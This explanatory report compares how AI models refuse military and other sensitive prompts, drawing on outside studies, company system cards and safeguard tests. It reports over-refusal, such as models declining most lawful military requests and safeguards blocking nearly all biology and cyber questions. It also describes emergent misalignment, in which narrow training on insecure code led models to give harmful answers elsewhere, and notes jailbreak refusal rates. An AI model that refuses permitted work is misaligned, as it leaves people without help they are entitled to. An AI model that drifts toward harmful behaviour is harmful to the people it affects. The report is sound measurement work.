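When FitzGerald and colleagues used only a judge for their military prompts, it marked many complete answers as refusals, typically because the violent content had triggered the judge's own safety training. They instead had software look for a refusal phrase first, and the judge then sorted the answers that contained one into refusals, deflections and cases where the model lacked information. A deflection without any of the phrases would presumably count as an answer, so the study may underestimate deflections. Three judges agreed on at least 98.6% of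 the answers, but they could all make the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet compared the judges' labels with a full set of answers labeled by people.

Scoring methods differ most on partial answers. Suppose an officer asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs, and the model replies only that patrols should stay alert and call in engineers. FitzGerald and colleagues would call this a deflection. The scoring instructions in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) group deflections with refusals, so the reply would count as a refusal. Anthropic's test of harmful requests would count it as a "harmless response", a category that covers both refusals and safe partial answers.

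### How the prompts change the rate

Suppose model A refuses 1% of routine prompts about supplies and 50% of sensitive prompts about air strikes, while model B refuses 3% and 40%. One tester uses 900 routine prompts and 100 sensitive ones. Model A's overall rate is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%

A second tester reverses the mix.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 routine prompts, 100 sensitive | 5.9% | 6.7% |
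| 100 routine prompts, 900 sensitive | 45.1% | 36.3% |

Model A looks lax in the first test and strict in the second, although it has not changed. The ranking also reverses, so even a comparison between two models can depend on the mix.

Two tests ranked the same two models in opposite order by refusal rate. On the 519 multiple-choice questions that Johns and colleagues drew from military texts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini refused none and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3%. On the 221 prompts that Army veterans wrote for FitzGerald and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% and DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8%. A buyer who had seen only the first test might have picked the wrong model for work like the veterans' prompts.

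### Figures from the companies

A system card is a report on a model's tests that the model's maker publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers tests of five recent models on harmful requests and on sensitive but acceptable ones, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports how often the models' answers to harmful requests gave no help with the harm, and how often the models refused acceptable requests.

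| Model | No help with harmful requests: model alone | In the Claude app | Refused acceptable requests: model alone | In the Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |

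Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a newer model with its own system card, so these figures are already one version behind.

Anthropic adds standing instructions to each conversation in the app. With these instructions, the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 helped with fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%, and the model refused acceptable requests slightly more often. A contractor's instructions could shift Claude Gov's refusal rate in the same way.

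The low refusal rates for acceptable requests are weak evidence about military use, because Anthropic built the tests around its public usage policy, which forbids some of the things a soldier might legitimately ask for. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded strictly and counted answers like this as failures, even though many of them discouraged drug use.

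OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its collection of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because a jailbreak is much harder to refuse than a plainly worded request.

OpenAI also trained Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users flagged as high risk. Its refusal rate can therefore depend on who is using it. The same technique might allow a looser setting for trusted government users, although OpenAI describes only the stricter one.

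### When safeguards count as refusals

Anthropic ran the tests in its system card without the real-time safeguards that customers get. Outside testers used Fable 5 with its safeguards on and got very different results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic tasks. Vals AI, a testing company, found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

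The outside tests used different prompts from Anthropic's, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference from its 0.01% figure, but they clearly played a large part. When the safeguards flagged a science question in Agents' Last Exam, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over mid-task. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. An answer from the older model is not exactly a refusal, but the user gets weaker help than Fable 5 would have given.

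Anthropic can change these results quickly. In August 2026 it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Claude Gov's safeguard cannot block anything, so Claude Gov would refuse less than the public service even if the two models had identical training.

### Studies of military prompts

FitzGerald and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of how models respond to military requests. They tested the veterans' deliberately sensitive prompts on 31 general-purpose models and three made by their own company, EdgeRunner AI. The table shows results for selected models. In a few remaining cases, the model lacked the information to answer.

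| Model | Answered | Deflected | Blank reply | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 33.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 95.2% |
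| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 96.7% |

Of the four companies with 2025 awards, OpenAI had the models that refused most. That may help explain why, according to OpenAI, the Defense Department asked it for models with "minimal refusal rates". But the general-purpose models in the study are all out of date now, and their successors may behave differently.

A model's settings can affect how often it refuses as much as its maker does. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the prompts when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first. The Grok edition on GenAI.mil also lets staff choose between reasoning modes. If it behaves similarly, two people could ask it the same question and get different results because they chose different modes.

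EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that public models serve soldiers poorly, but it also published a very poor result for one of its own products, which makes deliberate bias less likely. The veterans' prompts are private, though service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. The company also tested the models on 1,047 prompts that a language model had written in 62 categories, including geospatial intelligence, and offered that set to other researchers. Many of these prompts are unrealistic, and some are unanswerable because they refer to things that do not exist.

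Johns and colleagues, whose work the Office of Naval Research partly funded, gave models a multiple-choice test. The Chinese model Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest refusal rate, at 1.7%, or nine questions. It refused questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because they concerned borders and sovereignty. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six questions. The results reported for DeepSeek R1 are inconsistent, because they show refusals in nine subject categories but only seven refused questions in total.

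The low rates partly reflect the multiple-choice format, which lets a model pick one of three answers about the rules of engagement without writing anything that looks dangerous. The refusal rate for a staff officer's ordinary work therefore probably falls between the rates in the two studies, but neither study measured how often real military users ask each kind of question.

### The cost of removing refusals

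FitzGerald and colleagues also altered EdgeRunner 20B to make it refuse less, then tested its other abilities. One altered version answered 69.5% of the veterans' prompts instead of 3.0%, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. A more heavily altered version answered 93.1%, but its military scores fell by 14.3% and its general scores by 5.6%. (These are declines relative to the original scores, not percentage points.)

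The averages combine very different results. In the version that answered 93.1%, scores fell by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft but by only 4% on cyber questions. Scores on grade-school math did not measurably fall. The researchers looked for a pattern in the new errors and found none. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often.

This is a serious drawback for a military user, who may prefer a refusal to a confident mistake about an aircraft. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that developers should instead build military models without the unwanted refusals from the start. They may be right, but building such models is EdgeRunner's business, and the study did not test one.

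### Side effects of narrow training

Changing one kind of refusal could also affect a model's behavior in unrelated areas. Researchers call an extreme form of this emergent misalignment. In the experiments that made the term known, they trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* connects the problem to unlearning, training a model to lose a particular ability or habit. The study tracks the fall in refusals and also checks for toxic or biased answers.

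The concern for a government edition is that training it to help with military surveillance could also make it more willing to help an employee track a former spouse. A test limited to military requests would not reveal this.

The company made EdgeRunner 20B by giving an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, additional military training. The original refused 97.0% of the veterans' prompts and the military version 96.7%, so the training barely changed the refusal rate. When the researchers reduced refusals directly, one version answered 69.5% of the prompts but scored 13% lower on a test of common misconceptions, which has no obvious connection to warfare.

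Anthropic's recent models show a related trade-off in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests as a software agent, the model helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks more often than the other models evaluated, but also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both harmful and acceptable requests in the general tests in the Fable 5.1 system card.

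Claude Gov probably has smaller side effects than the models in these experiments. Anthropic has the original training data and methods, so it can mix examples of proper refusals into the new training and check whether other behavior has shifted. An outside developer with a finished model has fewer ways to do this. The training content also matters, and training a model to write lawful intelligence summaries is very different from training it to write secretly insecure code.

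Anthropic's usual safety tests would probably catch a large change for the worse but might miss a small one, particularly if it appeared only in long conversations or when combined with a contractor's instructions.

### What a fair comparison would require

The closest thing to a published refusal rate for a government edition is EdgeRunner's set of figures, but they describe military models from a small specialist company. A fair test of a government edition against its public counterpart would need several things:

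- Both models would receive the same prompts, covering routine military work, sensitive but lawful requests, and requests that both should refuse. The testers would publish a separate rate for each group.
- Invented reports with realistic Secret markings would stand in for classified documents, which nobody may give to the public model.
- The two models would be of the same generation. Otherwise the test might measure a year of general progress instead of the government training.
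- The testers would use identical standing instructions and reasoning settings, and would count blocks by outside software separately.
- Each prompt would run several times, and judges would sort the answers without knowing which edition had produced them.

The test would also need enough prompts to detect a small difference between the editions. With 221 prompts, a measured refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 7 percentage points, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.
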